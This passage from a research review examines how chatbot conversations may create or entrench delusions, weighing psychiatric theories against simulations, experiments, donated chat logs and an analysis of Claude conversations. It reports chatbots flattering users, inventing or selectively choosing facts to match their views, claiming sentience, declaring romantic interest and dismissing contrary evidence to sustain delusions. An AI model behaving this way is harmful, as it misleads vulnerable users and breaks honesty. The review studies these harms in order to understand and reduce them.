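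Patients with more severe delusions drew more beads before deciding, especially when the jars were hard to tell apart (r = 0.51, and 0.79 among unmedicated patients). The researchers had expected this reliance on early information to make patients decide sooner. But these patients changed their minds slowly, so they needed more evidence before they felt ready to choose. On the hardest jars, they were also more accurate than patients with milder delusions. The trait is therefore not simply a defect, and it might become harmful only when the early information is wrong.

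These results support the idea that established delusions involve strong priors, but the sample was only 24 patients, who had been ill for about 12 years on average. They also conflict with the earlier finding that patients with current delusions draw slightly fewer beads, and with *Cost Evaluation During Decision-Making in Patients at Early Stages of Psychosis*, in which patients with more severe delusions sampled less. Early and long-standing psychosis may differ, or the tasks may have produced different behaviour.

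Experiments with neutral beads may also understate the problem, because people rarely feel neutral when they talk to a chatbot about a suspected plot. *Bayesian reasoning with emotional material in patients with schizophrenia* compared 30 patients who had delusions with 32 healthy people. Both groups departed further from Bayes' rule when the material was emotional, and patients with more delusional symptoms departed further than other patients.

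The study of advice about historical dates is another test, because the weight of advice is the same fraction as in the precision formula. By that formula, patients treated strangers' advice as about 1.2 times as precise as their own answers, while healthy people treated it as about 0.6 times as precise, which fits the idea of weak priors. But the formula also implies that people should choose a date between their own answer and the advice, and few in either group did. The formula may describe the average of many decisions better than it describes any one of them. Similarly, a chatbot user might ignore nine replies and adopt the tenth outright.

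### Weak priors, strong priors

The theory uses weak priors to explain how delusions form and strong priors to explain why they last. Researchers have also found strong priors in people who hear voices. *Predictive coding and neurocomputational psychiatry* describes schizophrenia as a condition in which people give too much weight to priors, the reverse of the standard account. If weak and strong priors both count as support, finding either one is little evidence for the theory. In *A new predictive coding model for a more comprehensive account of delusions*, Harding, Wolpe and colleagues (2024) warn that the theory "seems able to accommodate all possibilities". One of them, Paul Fletcher, helped to develop it.

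Defenders reply that the weak and strong priors belong to different levels of the hierarchy or different stages of illness. *Perceptual multistability* (Safavi, Rolland and colleagues, 2025) reviews two experiments with ambiguous images that illustrate the difference between levels. One used a line drawing of a cube that can look as if it is seen from above or from below. Most people favour the view from above, but this built-in bias is weaker in people with schizophrenia, which suggests a weak prior. In the other, researchers led participants to expect an ambiguous sphere to rotate in a particular direction. This expectation had a larger effect on what people with more severe psychotic symptoms saw, which suggests a strong learned prior.

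*Influence of Prior Beliefs on Perception in Early Psychosis* tested both low-level and higher-level expectations at different stages of psychosis. People at risk of psychosis relied less on low-level perceptual expectations than first-episode patients did. First-episode patients relied more on higher-level, cognitive expectations than either the at-risk group or healthy people. These group differences roughly match what the defenders would predict. The symptom results fit less well, because stronger cognitive expectations were associated with delusion-like ideas only in the at-risk group, and there was no significant correlation when the at-risk and first-episode groups were combined.

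Another study, *No common factor for illusory percepts*, tested whether delusion-like ideas were linked to weak perceptual priors or strong cognitive priors, and found neither link. It measured the stability of perception differently from the earlier work, which may explain part of the disagreement. The reply makes the theory testable only if researchers state before an experiment which level they are measuring and what they expect at that stage of illness; if they choose the level after seeing the results, the objection still applies.

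Harding and colleagues think that levels and stages are not enough, because a theory of gradual revision does not explain well why some patients go from deep uncertainty to complete conviction in a moment. They add a second process, a fast first guess that the brain learns from experience. For example, someone who comes home to a smashed front door and scattered belongings sees at once that there has been a burglary. Slower inference normally corrects bad guesses, but it may fail when a person's priors have become uncertain. A woman who once interprets a colleague's smile as gloating may make that her first guess the next time he smiles. No one has yet formally tested this model on delusions. If it is right, a chatbot that repeatedly interprets a colleague's behaviour as hostile could teach a user to see hostility immediately.

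### One fault or two?

Two-factor theorists require two separate faults, but Corlett and colleagues think a single kind of fault may be enough to cause a delusion. In their account, perceptions and beliefs are inferences made at different levels of the same hierarchy. Disturbed prediction errors at a low level produce the strange experience, and the same disturbance at a higher level leaves the person unable to reject a bad explanation for it.

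This view has difficulty explaining the ventromedial patients, who lack the usual bodily response to familiar faces but have no delusion. Bortolotti and Miyazono doubt that it can explain them without two separate factors. Corlett and colleagues could say that the disturbance in these patients never reaches the higher levels. But then something must determine whether it does, and two-factor theorists could reasonably call that the second factor. Sterzer and colleagues also allow that errors in precision at different levels may be partly independent, which makes the two theories even more similar.

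Kengo Miyazono, Lisa Bortolotti and Matthew Broome have proposed two ways to combine the two-factor and prediction-error theories. In one, the first factor is a prediction error, such as the missing bodily response in Capgras. In the other, the second factor is excessive precision, which leads people to favour new observations over what they already believe. The second proposal resembles McKay's bias towards explanatory adequacy and has the same trouble explaining why a delusion lasts. The first seems safer, because it requires only that the missing response be surprising.

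One real disagreement would remain. Corlett and colleagues claim that a large enough disturbance at either a low or a high level can produce a delusion by itself. If they are right, a chatbot user could become delusional without ever having a strange experience. On the standard two-factor view, something abnormal must first suggest the idea, except in cases like folie à deux.

### What gives a chatbot's reply its weight

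In *Playing with the dials of belief*, Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) apply the theory to chatbots. They treat a chatbot's output as testimony and argue that design choices affect how much precision users give it. A chatbot with memory can return to a theme across many conversations, a stable persona can make it seem like one dependable source, and personal details make its replies feel well informed.

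Some experiments support parts of this theory. Morrin and colleagues cite a study in which longer answers made users more confident even when they were no more accurate. In another, people who thought a model was more intelligent took more of its advice, while believing it was conscious mattered less. When GPT-4 was given basic demographic facts about its opponent in a debate, it was more persuasive than a human about 64% of the time. These studies measured confidence, advice-taking and persuasion, so they make the theory's predictions about delusions plausible but don't test them.

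Trust can also spread from one subject to another. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* describes users who begin with ordinary tasks, find the chatbot competent, and later turn to personal or philosophical questions. A user whose chatbot has fixed fifty spreadsheets has good reason to give its replies about spreadsheets high precision. The chatbot has no comparable record on a manager's intentions, but the user may give those replies the same weight. Chatbots also adopt their users' wording and style, which probably increases trust. Augustin and colleagues note that researchers do not yet know whether this makes delusions more likely.

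Repeated agreement can make a belief harder to change even when it leaves the belief itself the same. Suppose the woman's estimate is 5.5, with a precision of 8, and the chatbot's next five replies also imply 5.5. There is no prediction error, so her estimate doesn't change. But if she gives each reply a precision of 4, her total precision rises to 28, and her sister's view now lowers her estimate only to 5.4. She would be harder to persuade, though she would seem no more suspicious to her family than before.

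She should not gain that precision if the chatbot is only restating her own account. A rival Bayesian theory, circular inference, proposes that people with schizophrenia make a similar mistake inside the brain, where signals loop between levels and the same information is counted more than once. *Experimental evidence for circular inference in schizophrenia* tested this by asking people how likely it was that a red fish came from one of two lakes. Baker and colleagues read the results as evidence that patients overcounted what they saw and gave too little weight to prior knowledge. A chatbot that rewords a user's ideas could create the same kind of loop outside the brain.

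### Contradiction and warnings

The formula alone implies that a blunt contradiction works best, because it produces the largest prediction error. If the chatbot told the woman that the right figure was 2, and she still gave the reply a precision of 4, her estimate would fall from 5.5 to 4.3. But people also judge a source by what it tells them. If she decided that her manager had tampered with the chatbot and cut the reply's precision to 0.25, her estimate would fall only to 5.4. A milder reply that implied a figure of 4 and kept its full precision would lower her estimate to 5.0. The prediction that a blunt contradiction will fail therefore depends on the extra assumption that an unwelcome reply damages trust in its source.

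Learning that a chatbot agrees with almost everyone should lower the weight a user gives its replies. If the woman learns this before she describes the meeting, she can give the reply little weight and stay near 3. If she learns it afterwards, she has to undo the reply's influence, because discounting only future replies would leave her at 5.5. General knowledge about chatbots may not be enough either. Ms. A understood well how language models work, and in the simulation in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, users who knew about sycophancy could still spiral.

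The effects of both agreement and contradiction should depend on the user's stage of illness. In the table, each person reads a chatbot reply that implies a value of 8, with a precision of 4, and then hears a relative's view that implies a value of 2, with a precision of 1. The starting figures are invented.

| User | Before the reply | After the reply | After the relative's view |
|---|---|---|---|
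| Ordinary prior (precision 4) | 3.0 | 5.5 | 5.1 |
| Weak prior, as in early psychosis (precision 1) | 3.0 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| Established delusion (precision 20) | 8.0 | 8.0 | 7.8 |

The person with a weak prior is the easiest for a chatbot to mislead and for a relative to help. The person with an established delusion hardly responds to either. Even if months of agreement from a chatbot seem to have no effect on that person, the effect may appear later, when treatment or family members try to change the belief.

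### Risky pairings of user and chatbot

In predictive processing, risk depends on the combination of user and chatbot. The same user could be fairly safe with a chatbot that gives short, tentative answers and forgets them after each conversation, but at high risk with one that knows their history and speaks confidently.

People in the early stages of psychosis are at high risk because new information changes their beliefs so much. People with established delusions are at risk of becoming harder to treat. Under the theory, anyone who trusts a chatbot more than the people around them is also at high risk, and Nielsen and Osler describe this pattern in some users. Psychosis may contribute to it, since Sterzer and colleagues suggest that psychosis can make other people seem unreliable. A man who distrusts his family and trusts his chatbot assigns high precision only to the chatbot.

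Drugs that affect dopamine might also change how much weight a user gives to replies. Early cases include people taking dopamine drugs for Parkinson's disease and people taking prescribed amphetamines. Morrin and colleagues caution that these users may have spent more time online or been vulnerable for other reasons.

The riskiest conversations concern questions that the user cannot easily check, especially what other people secretly think or intend. They are emotional and return to the same belief, and the chatbot answers at length and with confidence, drawing on details from earlier chats. If Baker's findings apply to conversation, the chatbot's first interpretation will influence the user more than its later ones, so a cautious reply later on may come too late. A user who asks when a train leaves is in much less danger, because the departure board will soon provide better evidence.

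## How confirmation misleads people with no deficit

All three theories trace delusions to something unusual in the person. But the man with the crackling wall became 70% sure that his neighbours had hidden a microphone simply because he made the ordinary mistake of treating ten replies from one chatbot as ten separate opinions. If that mistake is enough, most users could be misled in the same way, and the theories have to explain why so few become delusional.

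### A rational user and a flattering chatbot

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Kartik Chandra and colleagues simulate a user who applies Bayes' rule perfectly. She wants to know whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In the simulation they are safe, but she starts at even odds. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. The user tells the chatbot her opinion. The model draws it at random according to her current belief, so if she thinks there is a 60% chance that vaccines are dangerous, she voices that view 60% of the time.
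2. The chatbot privately receives two pieces of evidence, such as a headline about a study of vaccines and autism and another about a child's reaction to a flu shot.
3. The chatbot chooses one claim to pass on.
4. The user revises her belief, assuming that the chatbot picked a headline at random and reported it truthfully.

Her assumption is correct when the chatbot replies impartially. But some replies are sycophantic, and the probability of such a reply is called the sycophancy rate. In a sycophantic reply, the chatbot makes whichever claim best supports the opinion she has just voiced, even if it has to invent a headline. Chandra and colleagues cite a rough estimate of 50% to 70% for the sycophancy rate of leading models. The simulated chatbot isn't trying to persuade her of anything and doesn't need to know the truth.

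Each headline is weak evidence, pointing towards safety with probability 3/5 if vaccines are safe and 2/5 if they are dangerous. Every reply therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in one direction or the other. The researchers counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user became at least 99% sure, within 100 rounds, that vaccines are dangerous. The user reaches that threshold after hearing 12 more replies pointing to danger than to safety, since 1.5¹² is about 130. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations at each sycophancy rate from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1.

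With a fully impartial chatbot, the model's probabilities imply that fewer than 1 conversation in 100 ends this way. The share was significantly higher at a sycophancy rate of 0.1 and reached half at a rate of 1. At a rate of 1, the chatbot passes on no information about vaccines, and the user becomes convinced of whichever view happens to get ahead. If she first voices a doubt about vaccines, the reply raises her belief that they are dangerous from 50% to 60%. She is then more likely to voice the same doubt again, and further confirming replies raise her belief to 69% and then 77%.

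To separate the effect of flattery from that of falsehood, the researchers also simulated a chatbot that made random claims regardless of the user's opinion. At every rate above zero, it misled some users, but fewer than the sycophantic chatbot did. The extra harm came from the feedback between the user's opinions and the sycophantic chatbot's replies.

### True facts and forewarned users

A chatbot that never lies can still mislead a user by choosing which truths to mention. Suppose the user voices her doubt and the chatbot may report only real headlines. Both headlines favour safety 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), so the chatbot has a misleading one to report the other 64% of the time. An impartial chatbot would report a misleading headline only 40% of the time. In the simulations, restricting the chatbot to true claims made false certainty less common, but the number of users who reached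 it still rose significantly at a sycophancy rate of 0.1.

The researchers then warned the user by telling her exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its claims. She didn't know how often the chatbot would be sycophantic, so she estimated the rate during the conversation. This protected her much better. When the chatbot flattered her most of the time, she usually noticed and stopped learning from it. But at sycophancy rates from 0.1 to 0.5, significantly more users still became certain of the falsehood than with an impartial chatbot. Some replies at these rates are honest, so she is right to give each reply some weight, and an unlucky run of flattering ones can mislead her.

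When the user was forewarned, a chatbot that told only the truth was more misleading than one that could lie, and false certainty rose significantly from a rate of 0.2. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selective truths are harder to recognise as flattery than inventions. They compare the user to a judge who knows that a prosecutor is presenting evidence strategically but still convicts more often as a result.

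Two cases suggest that suspicion offers only limited protection outside the simulation too. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. Allan Brooks believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both men eventually suspected their chatbots were flattering them, but carried on. Unlike the simulated user, some people who notice flattery don't mind it.

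### False certainty is not a clinical delusion

The simulations show that someone can be misled without any fault in how she updates her beliefs. Being convinced by a chatbot is therefore weaker evidence that a person's reasoning is impaired. But her belief remains easy to correct, so the simulations do not show that she would develop a clinical delusion. Suppose she has reached odds of 99 to 1 that vaccines are dangerous and then reads about a large trial whose results are 1,000 times as likely if they are safe. Her odds fall to about 0.1 to 1, a probability of 9%. A person with a delusion would keep the belief or explain the trial away.

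False certainty is also easier to reach in the model than in most people's lives. The user starts undecided and hears only from the chatbot for 100 rounds. Chandra and colleagues report that spirals are less common if she starts with more confidence in the truth. They chose the other numbers arbitrarily as well, so the comparisons between chatbots are more informative than the frequencies of spirals.

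Many delusional ideas start out far less plausible than the idea that vaccines are dangerous. If the user gave an idea a probability of 1 in 10,000, she would need 35 more replies for it than against it to become 99% sure. She would also hardly ever bring it up, because the model assumes that people voice ideas in proportion to how strongly they believe them. Real people often talk about an unlikely idea because it frightens or excites them. A woman who keeps noticing the number 47 might ask about it every night while still thinking it is probably a coincidence. The model doesn't account for this behavior, which the aberrant salience theory describes.

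Chandra and colleagues regard their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot. That seems too strong, because the first simulated user updates her beliefs ideally but trusts the chatbot completely. Someone who ignores everything a chatbot tells him is a worse reasoner in some respects but is safer.

### Simulated paranoia

The vaccine model reduces a conversation to a series of yes-or-no claims. Sebastian Dohnány and colleagues instead had language models write both sides of a conversation, in the simulation from *Technological folie à deux* that began with a missed team lunch. One copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played a user with a set level of paranoia, and another played a chatbot with one of six personas, which ranged from reinforcing paranoia to asking questions. A separate copy rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. The full study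 ran 10 conversations for every pairing of user and chatbot, for a total of 300 conversations of 10 turns each.

Paranoia spread in both directions between chatbot and user. More paranoid messages from the chatbot predicted more paranoid ones from the user (a coefficient of 0.374), and vice versa (0.450). These figures account for how paranoid each speaker had already been, so they don't simply reflect a paranoid user staying paranoid.

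The result is better evidence about chatbots than about people. A language model told to act paranoid may escalate because dialogues with paranoid characters usually do, whereas a human user might change the subject or stop chatting. The researchers also assigned the chatbot's persona, on the assumption that a long conversation could produce a similar one. Even so, the simulation shows how readily a chatbot adapts to a user's suspicions.

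Augustin and colleagues object that a chatbot, unlike the dominant partner in folie à deux, has no delusion to pass on. Dohnány and colleagues say they use "belief" only as shorthand for a chatbot's ability to play someone who holds a belief. The objection does not undermine the feedback loop, since the chatbot in the vaccine model misleads people without having any view about vaccines.

Once a user begins to doubt a delusion, a human partner who shares it will usually defend it. A purely sycophantic chatbot should instead agree with the doubts as readily as it agreed with the delusion, which might speed up the user's recovery.

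### The rule behind 2-4-6

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested a similar idea on 557 adults recruited online, using a version of a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6, guessed the rule that had produced them and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A chatbot based on GPT-5.1 then showed them another sequence that fitted the rule, and they guessed again, for three rounds in all. The rule was that all three numbers were even.

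Most people guess a rule narrower than the true one, such as even numbers that go up by two. If the chatbot then shows them 8-10-12, a rational person should become more confident in the narrow rule. Suppose the numbers go up to 100 and the chatbot picks at random from all the sequences that fit the rule. There are 48 sequences that fit the narrow rule and 125,000 that fit the true one, so 8-10-12 is about 2,600 times as likely under the narrow rule. But if the chatbot chose 8-10-12 because it matched the guess, the sequence is not evidence for either rule. A sequence such as 2-8-14 would have ruled out the narrow rule.

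Batista and Griffiths prove that a group of rational people learns nothing on average from examples drawn from each person's own guess, although each person grows more certain. Suppose 1,000 people each give the true rule a 70% chance. After a long conversation, about 700 would be nearly certain of the true rule and 300 nearly certain of a false one. Their average confidence in the true rule would still be 70%, so a study that reported only averages could miss the harm.

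The experiment had five versions of the chatbot. These are the results for four of them:

| Sequences the chatbot showed | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen to fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Chosen by GPT-5.1 without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |

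GPT-5.1 with no instruction to agree had much the same effect as a chatbot told to confirm every guess. A fifth version was told to praise participants and make them feel intelligent, but could choose its own sequences. Of the participants who used it, 11.8% ended with the right answer.

The effects on confidence are clearer than those on discovery. The difference in discovery between confirming and contradicting sequences could easily be due to chance. The gap between unmodified GPT-5.1 and random sequences is much larger, but 16% of the people who saw random sequences gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those who saw confirming ones. The participants also had no stake in the answer, and a person who suspects a plot may be much harder to persuade in either direction.

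### Politics and personal quarrels

Agreement from a chatbot also affects opinions that people care about. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, using four political topics and four language models. Participants stated how strongly they supported a position, such as gun control, and how certain they were, and the researchers then assigned them to chatbots at random (Tech Policy Press, *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*). A brief conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people more extreme in their views and more certain of them, while a disagreeable chatbot had the opposite effect.

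Participants preferred the sycophantic chatbots and considered them unbiased, but saw the disagreeable ones as highly biased. This supports the predictive processing account's assumption that an unwelcome reply damages trust in its source. The researchers also separated two parts of sycophancy and found that one-sided facts drove the change in attitudes, whereas validation made the conversation more enjoyable. A chatbot that stopped complimenting its users but still selected facts to suit them might therefore do almost as much harm, as the simulations with true headlines also suggest.

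In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human respondents did. In three experiments with 2,405 people, some of whom discussed real conflicts, a single interaction with a sycophantic chatbot made participants surer that they were in the right in a personal dispute and less willing to repair the relationship. Such a dispute is closer to the start of a persecutory delusion than a number puzzle is, because it concerns another person's behaviour and the chatbot has only one side of the story.

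These experiments mostly compare chatbots that agree with chatbots that push back, so they are less informative about the effect of using an ordinary chatbot instead of none. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) report in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that standard models had no effect on attitudes in the political experiments.

### When agreeable advice helps

Conlon and Schwardmann compared decisions people made with and without a chatbot. About 1,500 Americans each made 10 decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest some money, estimate a tax bill or share a few dollars with a stranger. For each decision, they first said which way they were leaning. They then talked to a chatbot for about three minutes before making some of the decisions, and made the others without one.

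The chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the person's initial leaning than against it. Yet the conversations moved people away from their leanings, and brought those who had leaned in opposite directions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% thought the chatbot would push people further apart. When Conlon and Schwardmann made it more sycophantic, this effect shrank, but people still ended up no further apart than if they had decided alone.

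This is probably because the chatbot gave people useful information. Even a reply that favours one side can mention a point the person missed, and on questions with a correct answer, the conversations made people slightly more accurate. But in the number puzzle, the only new information participants received was the chatbot's choice of examples.

Delusional ideas resemble the puzzle more than the tax bill. A chatbot has plenty of information about tax, but its only information about what a user's neighbours are planning is what the user has told it. If it agrees with the user about the neighbours, it has no independent facts to offset that agreement. The reassuring results therefore apply least to conversations about delusional ideas. Confidence also rose in these experiments, by 0.12 to 0.14 standard deviations, including on questions where nobody could check whether the decision had improved.

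Conspiracy theories fall in between, because a chatbot can draw on public evidence about them. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers assigned people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory to a chatbot that argued for or against it. The chatbot could persuade people in favour of the theory. *Just the Facts* (2026), one of whose samples included 1,290 people who leaned towards a conspiracy theory, studies how conversations with AI reduce such beliefs. A chatbot can apparently sway people without a delusion in either direction, depending on which side it argues.

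### Influence that people do not notice

A chatbot's effect on someone over minutes may be a poor guide to its effect over months. One man with no previous mental illness reportedly spent more than 300 hours talking to a chatbot before the press reported his case. No experiment has lasted nearly that long, but Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, measured how influence builds up over several hundred trials.

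In one study, participants judged whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. They called 53% of the groups sad, when the correct figure was 50%. An image-recognition program trained on their answers exaggerated this slight bias and called 65% sad. Fifty new participants then gave an answer, saw the program's answer and could change their own. When the program disagreed, they switched on 33% of trials, compared with 11% for people who saw another person's answer.

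More importantly, the answers they gave before seeing the program's answer also changed. They called 51% of the groups of faces sad early in the experiment and 61% by the end. People who saw other people's answers showed no such change. When the researchers told participants that the program's answers came from a human, the figure rose only to 55%, so part of the program's influence came from participants believing it was a computer.

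In another task, participants estimated how many dots on a screen were moving to the right. They thought an accurate program had influenced them more than a biased one, though the two had influenced them equally. If chatbot users are similarly unaware of being influenced, asking them whether a chatbot has changed their beliefs will miss some of the changes.

These programs' bias stayed the same whatever the participant thought, so they were not sycophantic, and an accurate program improved people's judgement. The drift was also only a modest shift in how participants judged ambiguous pictures. It supports the idea that repeated exposure can change how people judge new cases for themselves, but a tendency to see sadness in faces is very different from a fixed belief about a neighbour.

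### Why so few heavy users develop delusions

Confirmation can make ordinary people too sure of themselves. If overconfidence were enough to cause a delusion, delusions should be common among heavy users. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and many of them may have been ill already. Augustin and colleagues point out that nobody knows how many heavy users stay well, so the risk for this group is unknown. They also stress that describing how chatbots amplify beliefs does not alone explain why only a minority of users are affected.

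Two-factor theory most easily explains why few heavy users develop delusions. If 1 in 100 heavy users had a recurring strange experience and 1 in 100 had impaired belief evaluation, and the two were unrelated, only 1 in 10,000 would have both. Everyone else might be misled for a while but would drop the belief when they met good evidence. The theory still has to account for people like Torres, who had no known impairment. Lost sleep or drugs might have temporarily weakened their belief evaluation. But if the delusion is the only evidence of impairment, the explanation is circular, so researchers would need to measure belief evaluation before the delusion appears. Its proponents must also establish whether months of confirming replies can replace the strange experience, as another person's testimony seems to do in folie à deux.

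According to the aberrant salience theory, delusions are rare because the state that produces them is uncommon and usually temporary. Yet many people sleep badly, take stimulants and talk to chatbots at night without coming to believe in hidden messages. The theory therefore has to explain why some of them are more sensitive, perhaps through factors such as the genetic risk and childhood adversity in Howes and Murray's model. It also needs a separate explanation for the experiments in which ordinary users became surer of their views on gun control without any sign that neutral events had begun to seem important to them. Either this is a different process from the one that leads to delusions, or excited and flattering replies can themselves make things seem more significant, which researchers could test.

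Predictive processing fits the experiments best but has the most trouble explaining why delusions are rare. Trust in chatbots varies by degree, so the theory predicts many people with slightly inflated confidence. To explain why a few go much further, it needs an account of what normally holds everyone else back. The obvious candidate is other people. The woman who rated her manager's hostility at 3, with a precision of 4, raises her estimate to 5.8 after five chatbot replies that imply 8, each with a precision of 1. If five colleagues also tell her it is 2, each also with a precision of 1, she ends at 4.4. A user who stops seeing colleagues and friends loses that correction, and what the chatbot has led her to believe about them may be the reason she stops.

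## What chat logs and hospital records show

Experiments with number puzzles and political opinions measure changes in confidence over a few minutes. Researchers have used users' conversations and psychiatrists' notes to study delusions that form or worsen over weeks. This evidence is more directly relevant to delusions but harder to interpret, because researchers did not randomly assign people to talk to an agreeable chatbot.

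### Nineteen donated chat logs

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, by Jared Moore and colleagues, draws on the conversations of 19 people who had reportedly suffered psychological harm from using chatbots. The logs came through a survey, journalists, and a support group called the Human Line Project. They contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the model is known, it is mostly GPT-4o. Half of the conversations had no more than 14 messages, but the longest had 5,067.

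The researchers used 28 codes, each a yes-or-no question about a message, such as whether the chatbot claims to be sentient or explains away contrary evidence. A message counted as delusional if the writer seemed to believe something impossible or wildly implausible, so jokes and fiction did not count. There were too many messages to code by hand, so the researchers used Google's Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, to score each one with the three preceding messages as context. It classified 15.5% of the users' messages as delusional and 21.2% of the chatbots' messages as claiming or suggesting that the chatbot was sentient.

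Figures like these are probably too high. In 280 checks on randomly chosen messages, Gemini found the relevant code in 49, while most human raters found it in only 25. One person's logs also account for 31% of the messages, so pooled percentages describe some users much better than others.

More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were counted as sycophantic, but that count covers six behaviours, one of which is summarising what the user has just said. Such summaries made up 36.3% of the chatbots' messages and need not involve any agreement. In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots gave the user or the user's ideas grand significance, for example by describing an idea as the kind that becomes "multi-billion-dollar IP". There is no matching set of logs from heavy users who stayed well, so these chatbots may have been no more flattering than usual.

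Nine of the 19 users developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light, and nine discussed whether the chatbot was sentient. Only three felt they were being watched. Several of the 19 first used the chatbot for ordinary or creative tasks. One asked for career advice and later planned a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing.

These beginnings fit the standard version of two-factor theory poorly, because few of the researchers' summaries mention a recurring strange experience that could have suggested the delusion. They fit predictive processing better, since under that theory trust in the chatbot gained on ordinary tasks can spread to other subjects. But a chat log contains only what people type, so it may not show that a user was hearing voices or had gone days without sleep.

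The logs also suggest that a chatbot can produce some of the effects that two-factor theory attributes to an impaired mind. One user showed the chatbot articles and friends' accounts that contradicted their discussions about AI sentience, and the chatbot dismissed them. In an example from the list of codes, a user's idea fails its first test, and the chatbot replies that they are still in "Phase 1" of verification. Someone who relied on such replies would seem to discount contrary evidence selectively, even if their own ability to evaluate beliefs was sound.

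### Messages that precede long conversations

Moore and colleagues also tested which messages came before long conversations. They compared how many messages followed those with and without each code, allowing for how far the conversation had already gone. The rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, and more than 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. Conversations also continued for longer after claims of grand significance and, as Augustin and colleagues note, after the chatbot endorsed the user's delusion.

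A chatbot's declaration of love might keep a user talking, but a user who is already absorbed in the conversation may both talk longer and prompt such declarations. Users often expressed romantic interest first, and after they did, the chatbot was much more likely to express it in its next three messages.

All three theories predict that long conversations are dangerous, so this finding does not help to choose between them. A long conversation gives a user more confirming replies to count as separate opinions, more hours without sleep, and more reason to think the chatbot knows them well.

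### A model of mutual influence

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Ashish Mehta and colleagues used the same 19 people's logs to estimate how users and chatbots influence each other. Their model predicts whether the next message will endorse a delusion:

log-odds of a delusional message = speaker's baseline + influence of the other's earlier messages + influence of the speaker's own earlier messages

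Every delusional message adds to these influences, and its effect then fades. The half-life is the number of turns the influenced speaker takes before half of the effect has gone. With two speakers, there are four pathways:

| Pathway | Initial strength | Half-life (turns) | Average strength across the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
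| User to own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The strengths are in log-odds, so an influence of 1.25 multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 3.5. A typical user's baseline probability is about 5%, and one delusional reply at full strength would raise it to 15%. The averages in the last column are larger than the fading influence of a single message would produce, because delusional messages in these logs often came close together and their effects added up.

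Users had by far the strongest immediate influence, but it faded almost at once, while the chatbots' influence on themselves lasted much longer. Five turns after a chatbot endorsed a delusion, that message still raised its odds of endorsing one again by about 37%, while a user's message from five turns earlier had almost no effect. One likely reason is that a language model generates each reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies.

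Even a sycophantic chatbot might go on defending a delusion for a while after the user begins to doubt it, if the chatbot tends to stay consistent with its earlier replies. Mehta and colleagues modelled only messages that endorsed delusions, not corrections or refusals, so they did not test what happens when a user has doubts.

To test whether the chatbots influenced the users at all, the researchers refitted the model without that influence. This version, which represents the sceptical view that a chatbot merely echoes a delusion that would have developed anyway, fitted the logs significantly worse. But with 390,000 messages, even a weak influence would be statistically significant, so the size of the effect is more informative. On average, the chatbots' messages raised the odds of a delusional message from the user by a factor of about 1.5, roughly as much as the user's own earlier messages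 did.

Even so, the model shows only that delusional replies tended to come before delusional messages from users. If a man becomes manic over one night, his messages may grow more delusional whatever the chatbot writes. In a model without data on his sleep or mood, the replies could wrongly appear to be the cause.

Human raters also disagreed with about a third of the delusional labels that the program gave to users' messages and a quarter of those it gave to chatbots' messages. The program read the three preceding messages as well, so a delusional reply from the chatbot may have made the program more likely to label the user's next message delusional. That would make the chatbot appear to influence the user even if it didn't.

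All 19 donors had shown signs of delusions, and the researchers excluded logs without such signs. The sample therefore omits people who received similar replies and dismissed them.

In one version of two-factor theory, impaired belief evaluation affects all new evidence, so people with the impairment should hardly respond to a chatbot. The results would count against this version if these users had the impairment, but nobody tested them for it. The replies influenced some users more than others. Someone one standard deviation above the average was influenced about three times as strongly as someone one standard deviation below. Two-factor theory would explain this difference by belief evaluation, aberrant salience by how meaningful the replies felt, and predictive processing by trust. The logs don't measure any of these, and 19 people are too few to estimate the variation well.

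### A week of Claude conversations

Logs from people who were harmed cannot show how common such conversations are. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic when they wrote the paper. To protect privacy, the researchers had Claude models classify the conversations and summarise groups of similar ones, and read none of the conversations themselves.

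A conversation had "reality distortion potential" if it could lead the user to false beliefs. The potential was severe if the chatbot confirmed a delusional belief or presented invented information as fact, which happened in 0.076% of conversations (about 1 in 1,300). In 0.048% (about 1 in 2,100), users showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, such as thanking Claude for opening their eyes or confronting a supposed conspirator. Most of these users expressed continued belief rather than regret.

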